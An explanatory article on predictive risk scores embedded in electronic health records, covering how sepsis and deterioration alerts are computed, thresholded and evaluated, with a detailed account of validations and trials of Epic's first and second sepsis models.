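# Risk scores computed inside electronic health records from routine tests, and the alerts they raise

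## How a score in the health record becomes an alert

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a hospital or clinic stores and displays a patient's tests, notes, orders and medication. Many hospitals also run predictive models inside it. Such a model automatically computes an embedded risk score from data already on file, such as a white cell count, a pulse or a drug order. The score is a number used to rank patients by their chance of a given illness or event. When the score reaches a preset level, called the alert threshold, the software notifies a nurse or doctor.

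Most published deployments concern sepsis (organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection) or deterioration (a decline that can end in intensive care or cardiac arrest). Outpatient clinics have tried scores that identify patients whose routine blood tests suggest colorectal cancer or liver scarring. Staff calculated warning scores on paper before computers did. A computer can rescore every patient in a hospital every 15 minutes at almost no cost, but each alert requires a staff member to look at the chart and perhaps walk to the bedside. These illnesses are rare enough that most alerts concern patients who do not have them.

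### From blood sample to model input

A doctor orders a blood test for a hypothetical patient, a 70-year-old woman on a surgical ward. At 6:00 a nurse draws the sample and takes the patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure. The laboratory's computer system passes the test results to the EHR, but the nurse types in the other readings, perhaps at once, perhaps hours later. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran a model at the University of Michigan's hospital that predicts infection with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. They allowed for a lag of up to eight hours, the length of a nursing shift, in non-urgent entries. Staff can also backdate a reading to the time they took it. The chart will then show a pulse at 6:00, even if nobody had entered it when a model ran at 7:00.

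The readings must then reach the model in the same form as the data it was trained on. Developers usually train models on a research warehouse, a cleaned-up copy of the record, and at Michigan new data took between a day and a week to get there. A live model needs a faster route. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes one built at Stanford, where the EHR comes from Epic Systems. The software queries Epic's live database and translates each item into its warehouse equivalent, so that a potassium result, for example, is represented the same way in use as in training.

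Hospitals that buy a model have similar work to do. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the vendor supplied a sepsis model's design and list of inputs, and staff at the Mass General Brigham hospitals matched each input to their own data and retrained the model on about 250,000 of their own encounters. Some models also need data that the standard connections to the record don't provide. Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, fed 550 variables per child into a model for the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Epic's version of FHIR, the common standard for exchanging health data, could not list who was currently on the unit or retrieve the doses nurses had given, so the team also had to use Epic's proprietary interfaces.

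Some inputs will be missing. Perhaps nobody has measured our patient's lactate since yesterday, and the oxygen field is blank. The simplest remedy is to carry the last value forward. Another is to assume a typical value, as the Mass General Brigham team did when they took a blank oxygen field to mean the patient was breathing room air. Some models can also accept missing values because they were trained on data that had them. Statisticians often prefer multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and combines the results. However, *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* concludes that multiple imputation may be too slow for real-time use, and that carrying values forward performs reasonably well where staff measure often. A whole data request can also fail, in which case Tweedy and colleagues used the most recent data they had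 saved.

### How the model computes a number

The simplest scores are fixed formulas, so patients with the same readings get the same score. One example is the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), the test case in *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* (Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues, 2021). MEWS gives points for four vital signs and for how responsive the patient is, and it doesn't use blood tests. If our patient has a systolic blood pressure of 95 (1 point), a pulse of 115 (2), 22 breaths a minute (2) and a temperature of 38.6°C (2), and is fully alert (0), she scores 7.

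A regression model weighs its inputs according to what happened to past patients. Logistic regression, the usual kind, multiplies each input *x* by a fitted weight *b*, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The Michigan infection model's developers first divided every numerical input into five bands, so that a very low reading and a very high one could each have its own weight.

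Tree-based models consist of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions (is the pulse above 110, and if so, are platelets below 100?) and ends in a number. In gradient boosting, a common variant, the computer fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones, and the trees together give the score. Trees can pick up combinations that a plain regression misses unless someone adds them to the model, such as a fast pulse that matters only when blood pressure is low.

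More complex models predict better than simpler ones, though by less than one might expect. Researchers usually compare them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, fitted several kinds of model to the same children's intensive care records. Twelve hours before an emergency, boosted trees reached 0.93 and regression 0.90. A boosted model with only 12 inputs reached 0.87. When the team later ran the large and small tree models on live patients, the large one caught 73% of emergencies and the small one 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

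More complex scores do not always perform better. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores over 362,926 hospital encounters. A boosted-tree AI model performed best, but the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a points score that needs no computer, outperformed the other two AI scores.

### Schedule, threshold and silencing

Corbin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trigger for the calculation. An event trigger runs the model for one patient when a clinician does something in the record, such as signing an order. A timed trigger runs it at fixed intervals for a batch of patients. Sepsis and deterioration models mostly use timed triggers. The Mass General Brigham model runs every 15 minutes and the Philadelphia model every 30, while Michigan's infection model ran once a day. In Philadelphia, a run took a median of about eight minutes for some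 96 children, and 18 runs in three months took longer than the 30 minutes between scheduled starts.

When and how a score is calculated affects how many alarms staff get. Gadhoumi and colleagues computed MEWS for 3,410 intensive care patients in several ways. Recalculating it whenever a new vital sign arrived produced 0.19 false alarms per hour. Calculating it every two hours, from the worst readings in that period, produced 0.08 per hour and still caught about 80% of emergencies.

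The health record system then compares the score with a threshold. The choice of threshold depends on staffing as well as medicine. In Philadelphia, the researchers chose the level that would have caught 80% of emergencies in older records. At Duke Regional Hospital in North Carolina, the team behind a new deterioration score plans to set separate thresholds for critical, high and medium risk, based partly on how many patients its nurses have time to see. A score need not be a probability. The Mass General Brigham sepsis model uses a scale from 0 to 100, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

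Suppose our patient's score crosses the threshold at 9:00 and is still high at 9:15. Without a further rule, her nurse would get a second alert, then a third. Most systems therefore have a silencing period, a fixed time after an alert when the software suppresses further alerts for the same patient. In *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden*, Handler, Feied and Gillam (2021) argue that the first correct alert about an event has value, while later ones for the same event add little and may do harm by interrupting people. They found no earlier account of the technique, which they call snoozing, though *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) had already described a 30-minute silence after each alarm in intensive care. In Philadelphia the silence lasted 12 hours. A patient can get worse during a long silence. The circulatory-failure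 system partly addressed this risk by allowing new alarms 25 minutes after a patient's circulation had failed and recovered during the silence.

### Who gets the message

At Duke University Hospital, the alert goes to the charge nurse of the Patient Response Team. The hospital switched on its deterioration score in May 2025, according to an April 2026 update from DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute. The software recalculates the score every 20 minutes for patients in step-down units, which sit between ordinary wards and intensive care. When a patient's score crosses the threshold, the nurse gets a page with the patient's record number and bed, the words "HIGH risk of deterioration in the next 12 hours" and the time of the calculation. The nurse receives an average of 8.7 of these pages a day. After working with the system, the nurses helped lengthen the silencing period from four hours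 to six and remove patients on comfort care from the list.

At Duke Raleigh, a sister hospital, a nurse on the rounding team responds to the page by reading the chart and then briefly checking the patient at the bedside. If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls the rapid response team (critical care staff who go to ward patients in trouble) and talks to the attending physician. If the concern is less serious, the rounding nurse tells the doctor on call and the bedside nurse. The rounding nurse also keeps the patient on the list for the next 24 hours and writes a note, which lets the hospital compare pages sent with notes written.

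The person who receives an alert may also do nothing. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Duke alert, which used NEWS, fired 175,357 times in a year and that nurses ignored 86% of the alerts. Alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss alerts after many useless ones, is a major drawback of these systems.

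Alerts take several formats, including a page to a team. The most common, according to Amusa and colleagues, is the pop-up, a window that the user must acknowledge before continuing. Pop-ups and pages are both interruptive alerts. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* describes a pop-up that recommends a consultation with addiction specialists when a clinician opens the chart of a patient whose opioid misuse score meets the cutoff. Some pop-ups also link to an order set, a bundle of ready-made orders for a condition such as suspected sepsis, so that the clinician can act from the same window.

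Passive display shows a score without interrupting anyone. At Stanford, a score can appear as a column in the patient list, and a clinician who hovers over it sees its recent course and the inputs that contributed most. But a busy doctor may never look. A worklist falls between passive display and active notification. It lists the patients above a threshold, ranked by risk, for someone whose job is to work through them. Hospital pharmacists have used one to find patients at risk of harm from their drugs. Hospitals can also combine formats, and Tweedy and colleagues suggest passive display for moderate scores and active notification only for the highest.

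### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose a system scores 1,000 hypothetical patients once each, and 30 of them are ill. Its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, is 60%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the illness it does not flag, is 90%.

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 97 | 115 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 873 | 885 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

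Staff get 115 alerts, 18 of which are for patients who are ill. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true cases, is 18/115, or 16%. The number needed to evaluate (NNE), the number of patients staff must check to find one true case, is 1/PPV, or about six. Another 12 ill patients trigger no alert, and staff will miss them unless they notice them by other means.

The 97 false alerts come from the sheer number of well patients. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, give the general formula, in which prevalence is the share of scored patients who are ill:

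PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The same system would have a PPV of 60% if 200 of the 1,000 patients were ill, and 6% if only 10 were. On general wards, Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the rate of deterioration at about 2 per 100 patients per day. At that rate, even a score with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a PPV of about two-thirds, and lowering the specificity to 96% halves the PPV.

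The AUROC does not account for prevalence, and it averages over every possible threshold, including ones no hospital would use. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two hypothetical scores. The first has an AUROC of 0.93. At a sensitivity of 85%, its PPV is about 11% and it produces 16 calls a day for every 100 patients. The second has an AUROC of 0.88, but at a sensitivity of 70%, its PPV is 30% and it produces six calls a day for the same number of patients. A ward with few nurses might well prefer the second. Romero-Brufau and colleagues want developers to report sensitivity together with the PPV, the NNE or the expected rate of alerts for each threshold a hospital might choose.

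That last quantity is a form of alert burden, the number of alerts staff must handle per patient, per day or per true case found. Having too few alerts can also be a problem, because in the experience of Romero-Brufau and colleagues, staff who rarely get an alert forget what to do with one. Whether a PPV of 16% is acceptable depends on what each alert leads to. Six quick bedside checks may be worthwhile to catch one patient on the way to a cardiac arrest, but six scans or courses of antibiotics may not be.

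### Ninety-six scores a day

The 1,000 patients above each got one score, but a system that runs every 15 minutes scores each patient 96 times a day. In *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, the model made 109,913 predictions for 445 patients during ten days of live use, an average of about 247 per patient.

Suppose each score has a specificity of 99%, much higher than the 90% in the table, so it has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a well patient. If the 96 scores were independent, a well patient's chance of getting through the day without a false alarm would be 0.99⁹⁶, or 38%. The system would flag the other 62% of well patients at least once.

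A patient's successive scores are correlated, so the true figure is lower. A pulse of 115 at 9:00 is probably still near 115 at 9:15, and a blood result stays in the record until the next sample. If no patient's score changed all day, the system would flag only 1% of well patients, but it would flag each of them 96 times. The average would still be 0.96 false alarms per well patient per day, the same as with independent errors. Silencing repeat alarms helps more when they are concentrated in a few patients. A six-hour silence after each alarm would cut a constantly flagged patient's 96 alarms to four, but it would remove only about a fifth of the alarms from independent errors, which are spread over many patients.

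Any accuracy figure depends on what the evaluators count. Tweedy and colleagues found that P-WIN's PPV was 12% per admission, meaning that about one in eight children who set off any alert had a first emergency that the model had caught in time. Per alert, the PPV was 4%, or one true alert in every 25. The per-admission figure suits a hospital unit that uses alerts to choose which patients to watch, while the per-alert figure better describes the experience of the person carrying the pager. The choice of what to count can also change a comparison between models. Mehta and colleagues compared their model with the unit's older rule-based tool at equal sensitivity. The older tool needed 1.6 times as many flagged admissions per true case, but it fired more than three times as often per patient-day. The dispute over the second Epic Sepsis Model stems from a similar choice between judging a model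 once per hospital visit and judging every score it produces.

Evaluators must also decide how long before an event an alert can come and still count as correct. Tweedy and colleagues accepted alerts between 1 and 24 hours ahead, because they thought less than an hour left too little time to act. Gadhoumi and colleagues also treat alarms that come too early or too late as false. A wide window makes a model look more accurate, because a patient who is frail for days will eventually set off an alert. In Philadelphia, some children had an alert nearly every 12 hours, as often as the silencing rule allowed, in the three days before their first emergency.

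### Finding out whether an alert helps

Hospitals usually begin with a silent run, in which they run the model on live patients and store its scores without showing them to clinicians. This tests the data connections as well as the model. Corbin and colleagues silently ran 12 models, each of which predicts, when a doctor orders a blood test, whether a given result will be abnormal. All 12 had a lower AUROC on live patients than on the old records, with drops ranging from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium.

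Ötles and colleagues looked for the cause of such gaps. Their live model had an AUROC of 0.767 over 26,864 hospital stays, against 0.778 in the previous year's warehouse data. That drop could be chance, but the average squared error of the predicted risks rose from 0.163 to 0.189, well beyond what chance would explain. To separate the causes, they waited until the warehouse had caught up, then scored the same live year again from its cleaned-up data. Any difference between the two sets of scores must come from how and when the data arrived. These differences in the data accounted for most of the gap. Changes in patients and care mattered less, even though the live year fell in the COVID-19 pandemic.

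Silent trials occasionally expose a serious failure. *The silent trial* reports on a model for kidney obstruction in infants whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The developers traced the failure partly to a change in image format and a different mix of ages, and after they fixed the model it scored between 0.85 and 0.91. The way these trials are run varies considerably. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported technical accuracy, but far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians found at the time.

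In a silent run, staff do not see the alerts, so their response cannot affect the count of false alarms. Once nurses act on alerts, some of the patients they rescue will look like false alarms because the predicted collapse never came. But a silent run cannot show whether anyone would have acted on an alert, or whether acting would have helped. P-WIN flagged 73% of 99 emergencies in its silent run, while the staff's own twice-daily huddles had picked out 23%. These figures do not show how many of those children would have fared better with an alert.

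The easiest way to study patients' outcomes is to compare them before and after the alerts begin. Amusa and colleagues cite COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego. Researchers there studied 6,217 patients with sepsis over the 705 days before the alerts began and the 145 days after, and found that the in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower with the alerts. But other changes could explain a difference like this, such as new staff, new treatments, a milder season, or a sepsis campaign that started in the same month. Alerts can also lead doctors to diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among diagnosed patients even if the alerts save nobody. Comparing against hospitals without the alert over the same period helps account for the other changes, but not for the extra diagnoses.

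Regression discontinuity uses the alert threshold to estimate the alert's effect. If staff see an alert only at a score of 60 or more, patients who score 59 and 61 are nearly alike except that one group set off an alert. A jump in outcomes at 60 is then good evidence that the alert caused it. Corbin and colleagues point out that the result holds only for patients near the threshold. It is weak evidence about someone who scores 95, and the design fails if clinicians can see the score whatever its value. Repeated scoring also blurs the comparison, since a patient at 59 may reach 61 15 minutes later.

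In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' alerts staff see, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance. The software can randomise individual patients, withholding the alerts for some of them. But a nurse who learns from one patient's alerts may treat the next patient differently, so investigators often randomise whole wards or hospitals, or switch the alert on at one site after another in random order. Randomised trials give the best estimate of the alert's average effect, but they need many patients and, when whole hospitals are randomised, years of organisation. They test the score and the staff's response together, so a finding of no benefit could mean that the score was poor, the alert came too late or nobody acted on it. Investigators need a record of what staff did after each alert to separate these explanations.

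## The first Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 Epic Systems released a sepsis model that hospitals could switch on in the health record software they already had. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it by June 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as its first independent validation. Epic released a replacement in 2022, but Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that more than 100 organisations still used the original in August 2025.

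The model is a penalised logistic regression. Fitting keeps its weights close to zero unless the data strongly support larger ones, which keeps a model with many inputs from learning chance patterns. Epic built its model from about 405,000 encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki that the company tried hundreds of possible inputs and kept 50, including laboratory results, vital signs, past hospital visits and medication orders. The score runs from 0 to 100, but Epic suggested an alert threshold of 5 to 8.

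Epic's customers already had the data connections that a home-made model needs, so adopting the score took little work. But they had limited information about its accuracy. Epic's own documents gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Yasir Tarabichi, a lung specialist, ran a trial of the model at the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland. In his 2021 talk to Ohio hospitals, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, he recalled that more than 100 institutions were using the model, "but where was the data?"

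### The Michigan validation

Michigan had a licence for the model, and Karandeep Singh, a physician there, chaired the committee that oversaw machine learning in the university's health system. His team examined the scores the model had given 27,697 adults during 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. The team counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis.

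The model's AUROC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that at a threshold of 6, which Michigan used, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a PPV of 12%. It set off alerts in roughly 6,900 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases.

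A PPV of 12% means that staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would check about eight patients to find one who had sepsis at some point in the stay. If they rechecked a patient every time the score was high, they would need 109 checks to find one case of sepsis occurring within the next four hours.

The model flagged about a fifth of the patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed. The most quoted result, that it identified only 7% of them, is misleading because the 7% is a share of all 2,552 patients with sepsis, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* makes clear. It represents 183 patients who had an alert but did not get antibiotics before sepsis or within three hours after it. The share of missed patients that the model caught also depends on how many patients both the model and the clinicians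 missed. Of the 1,709 patients without an alert, 60% got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. Clinicians were therefore late with some 870 patients, including the 183 whom the model flagged. The other 660 correct alerts were for patients who got timely treatment.

### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the Michigan configuration hypothetical and said that each hospital must tune the model before use. It said that a threshold of 6 was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to catch more possible cases, but that doctors and ward nurses should have a higher one. Epic also said that the model might have kept the same 183 patients from being overlooked.

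The threshold argument is weak because Michigan's real alerts fired at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but also lowered sensitivity below 33%, and changing the threshold does not affect the AUROC. Another group compared the model with older checklists for sepsis and organ failure at five hospitals. TechTarget reports that at thresholds of 8 to 10, the model was more specific than the checklists but missed a larger share of cases and was slower than two of them.

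Epic had a better answer to the charge of secrecy, since administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs, and Epic posted accuracy figures on a website for customers. The Michigan team objected that such documents were confidential and had not been peer reviewed, so a hospital had to rely on Epic's figures unless it ran its own test. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. The association does not show whether the alerts caused the reduction.

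Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis. Singh objected that billing practices differ between hospitals and even departments, so the codes are a poor guide to who was ill. The Michigan team instead used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which depend on recorded signs of infection and organ damage. The choice of definition can change the number of cases considerably. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the Mass General Brigham team found 5,832 cases among 198,494 encounters under one standard definition and 2,366 under another.

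The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis starts. Epic had dated it from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company had therefore trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since it addressed a different question. But a hospital buys an alert to find patients whose sepsis its staff have not yet recognised, and it could not learn from Epic's figures how many of those patients the model would find.

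### A score that repeats the doctor's suspicion

Suppose the doctor treating our 70-year-old surgical patient suspects at 9:00 that she has an infection, and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and an antibiotic. At 9:15 the model runs again. Antibiotics are among its inputs, and in the training data, patients who had just started them developed sepsis far more often than others. Her score rises past 6, and the doctor gets an alert about a patient who is already being treated. If she turns out to have sepsis, an evaluator will count the alert as correct.

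Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much of the model's accuracy depended on it. They studied 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The team then took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times, again with an alert threshold of 6.

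| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before criteria and before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row is no better than chance, because sepsis occurred in 4.9% of hospitalisations and a nurse who picked patients at random would also be right about 5% of the time. Blood cultures made the most difference of the four kinds of order. The AUROC was 0.53 using only scores from before a culture order, compared with 0.61 using only scores from before a fluid order. Doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect an infection. Jenna Wiens, the senior researcher, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflect what clinicians already think, even if unintentionally, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis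 detection* (2024).

The drop may also have occurred because the model had less data early on. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on file when treatment began, and 79 by the time the criteria were met. To test this, Kamran and colleagues compared patients with similar amounts of data. The model still did worse before treatment in every group, though the gap narrowed as the data increased. They also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, with no information about current orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a smaller drop than the Epic model's, from 0.62 to 0.47.

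So leakage explains part of the drop, but the simple model did hardly better than chance either. Sepsis may be very hard to predict before a doctor suspects it, at least from these data. The method may also somewhat understate how well the models perform. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while patients without it stayed a median of 86 hours and had much longer to produce one high score. An order for lactate or fluids is also only a proxy for suspicion, since doctors order both for other reasons.

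*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from live use. It covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023, where the model triggered a pop-up when a doctor or nurse opened the chart. The pop-up appeared in 7,183 visits. The patient had sepsis at some point in 2,253 of these (31%), but sepsis began within six hours after the alert in only 550 (7.6% of visits with a pop-up). About half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after its onset, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Some alerts may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that the sepsis definition requires, which would make the model look better than it was.

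### Why results differed between hospitals

Outside tests of the model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The choice of cut-off explains some of that range, as the Michigan table shows, but hospitals differed even when researchers used the same method. When Wong and colleagues ran the old model silently beside its replacement at four health systems, the old model's AUROC before the onset of sepsis ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, its PPV was between 7% and 14%.

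A team from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University in St Louis looked for the reasons in more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. This is probably because very sick patients have fast pulses and abnormal blood tests for many reasons, so those with sepsis stand out less. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the three factors, because a large referral centre usually has all of them. But the pattern suggests that Michigan, itself a referral centre, was a difficult setting for the model.

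A hospital's patients can also change quickly, as happened in the spring of 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems around the time of each system's first COVID-19 case. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had cancelled planned operations and had 6,634 patients, but alerts had risen to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

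Healthier patients staying away would have raised the share of patients with alerts but not the number of alerts, so the 43% increase in alerts reflects an influx of patients with high scores. The study did not check how many alerts were correct. Many of these patients were dangerously ill, and more than a quarter of those hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics do not work against viruses.

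Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. MetroHealth also seems to have suspended its system for a time. The project timeline in Tarabichi's talk marks a "COVID Snooze" in the first half of 2020. In the other systems, the daily number of alerts kept rising, and the total across all 24 hospitals, counted as if Michigan's alerts were still on, reached 1,504 in the fifth week after the first case.

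### The MetroHealth trial

MetroHealth had by then finished the strongest test of whether the model's alerts help. Its staff first ran the model silently for nine months in the emergency department, at a threshold of 5. Among patients with a suspected infection, the model flagged 89.5% of those who went on to die or spend three days in intensive care, with a specificity of 68.4% and a PPV of 27%. These figures are not comparable with Michigan's, since MetroHealth looked at a more serious outcome in a group where it was more common. The hospital cared more that the alert came before the antibiotics in 54% of cases, so acting on it could have led to earlier treatment.

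*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 598 patients in the trial, which ran from August to December 2019. The software assigned patients to groups by the last digit of an internal ID number, which is unrelated to how ill someone is, though this is not true randomisation. For 285 patients, an alert put a flag on the department's track board, the shared screen that lists everyone being treated, and notified an emergency department pharmacist. Staff saw the flag but not the score. For the other 313 patients, the software recorded the alert but showed it to nobody. Before the trial, the hospital had trained its staff and standardised its response to sepsis for all patients, so both groups benefited from these changes.

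The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them (p = 0.039). With the alerts, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 0.6 hours instead of 1.4, and the time from order to administration was 0.4 hours instead of 0.7. About 70% of patients in each group received antibiotics, so the alerts led doctors to treat patients sooner but not to treat more of them. The groups did not differ in their use of intravenous fluids.

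Patients in the alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital than those in the comparison group, with a median of 24.1 days against 22.5 (p = 0.011). Fewer of them died in hospital, 13 (4.6%) against 25 (8.0%), but with so few deaths this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

In Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, Tarabichi explained that the model could do so badly at Michigan and still help in Cleveland because a validation measures the model alone, whereas the trial measured whether doctors did better with it. Even when a doctor already suspects sepsis, an alert can bring in a pharmacist who gets the drug to the bedside sooner. That fits the shorter time between order and administration. It is probably only part of the explanation, because the alerts also helped the 341 patients whose score crossed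 the threshold before they had antibiotics. Their median wait was 2.7 hours with the alerts and 3.6 hours without.

The trial could not separate the flag's effect from that of the pharmacist's involvement, and it took place in one emergency department whose staff knew which patients had flags. Barey told Siwicki that it ended early because the new workflow was so effective, after which MetroHealth turned the flags on for everyone. Stopping a trial early because the results look good tends to exaggerate the benefit. Treatment was not faster everywhere. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used the model.

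## The second Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It replaced the regression formula with gradient-boosted trees that use 66 inputs, which Epic chose from 900 candidates. Epic also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and trained the new model on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition common in research. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if clinicians suspect an infection, as shown by a culture and antibiotics, and the patient's score on a standard scale of organ failure worsens by at least two points.

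Hospitals can also train the new model on their own records, which Epic calls localisation. Those that don't get the global version, which Epic trained on data from only a few hospitals. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model, but that figure comes from three studies that all tested the first version.

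### Accuracy at four health systems

Wong and colleagues ran the largest test of the second model. Their team included Singh and Tarabichi from the earlier Michigan and MetroHealth studies. The test covered 227,091 encounters between 2023 and 2025 at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), six Emory hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth. All four systems had fine-tuned the model on local data, and its alerts were live.

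The team evaluated the model in two ways, ignoring scores from after sepsis began in both. In the encounter-level evaluation, they judged the model once per hospital visit and counted an alert as correct if the score crossed the threshold at any time before sepsis began, even days before. In the prediction-level evaluation, they judged every score and counted one above the threshold as correct only if sepsis began within a set time, such as four hours. To compare the sites fairly, the team set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of its sepsis cases at the encounter level.

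| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| NNE, sepsis within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| NNE, sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| NNE, sepsis at any later time in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

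The new model outperformed the old one at every site. It still flagged about 19% of encounters at Michigan, compared with 5% at MetroHealth. The model's AUROC was highest at MetroHealth, but its PPV was not, because so few patients there had sepsis.

The three NNE rows use the same scores and thresholds and differ only in how soon sepsis must follow. Suppose our 70-year-old surgical patient scores 40 on Monday morning and meets the sepsis criteria on Tuesday evening. That score is a false alarm if sepsis must begin within 4 or 12 hours, but correct if it may begin at any time in the stay. Wong and colleagues suggest that the whole-stay figure suits a response such as adding a patient to a watch list. The 4-hour figure is the relevant one for a nurse who goes to the bedside expecting sepsis that evening, and it is about nine to fifteen times worse at most sites and three times worse at Emory.

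At Michigan, the old model did no better than chance once researchers dropped scores from after the first treatment order. The new model did much better on a similar test. Its encounter-level AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues kept only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The median correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before such an order, depending on the site, but at OHSU at least a quarter of correct alerts came with or after the order.

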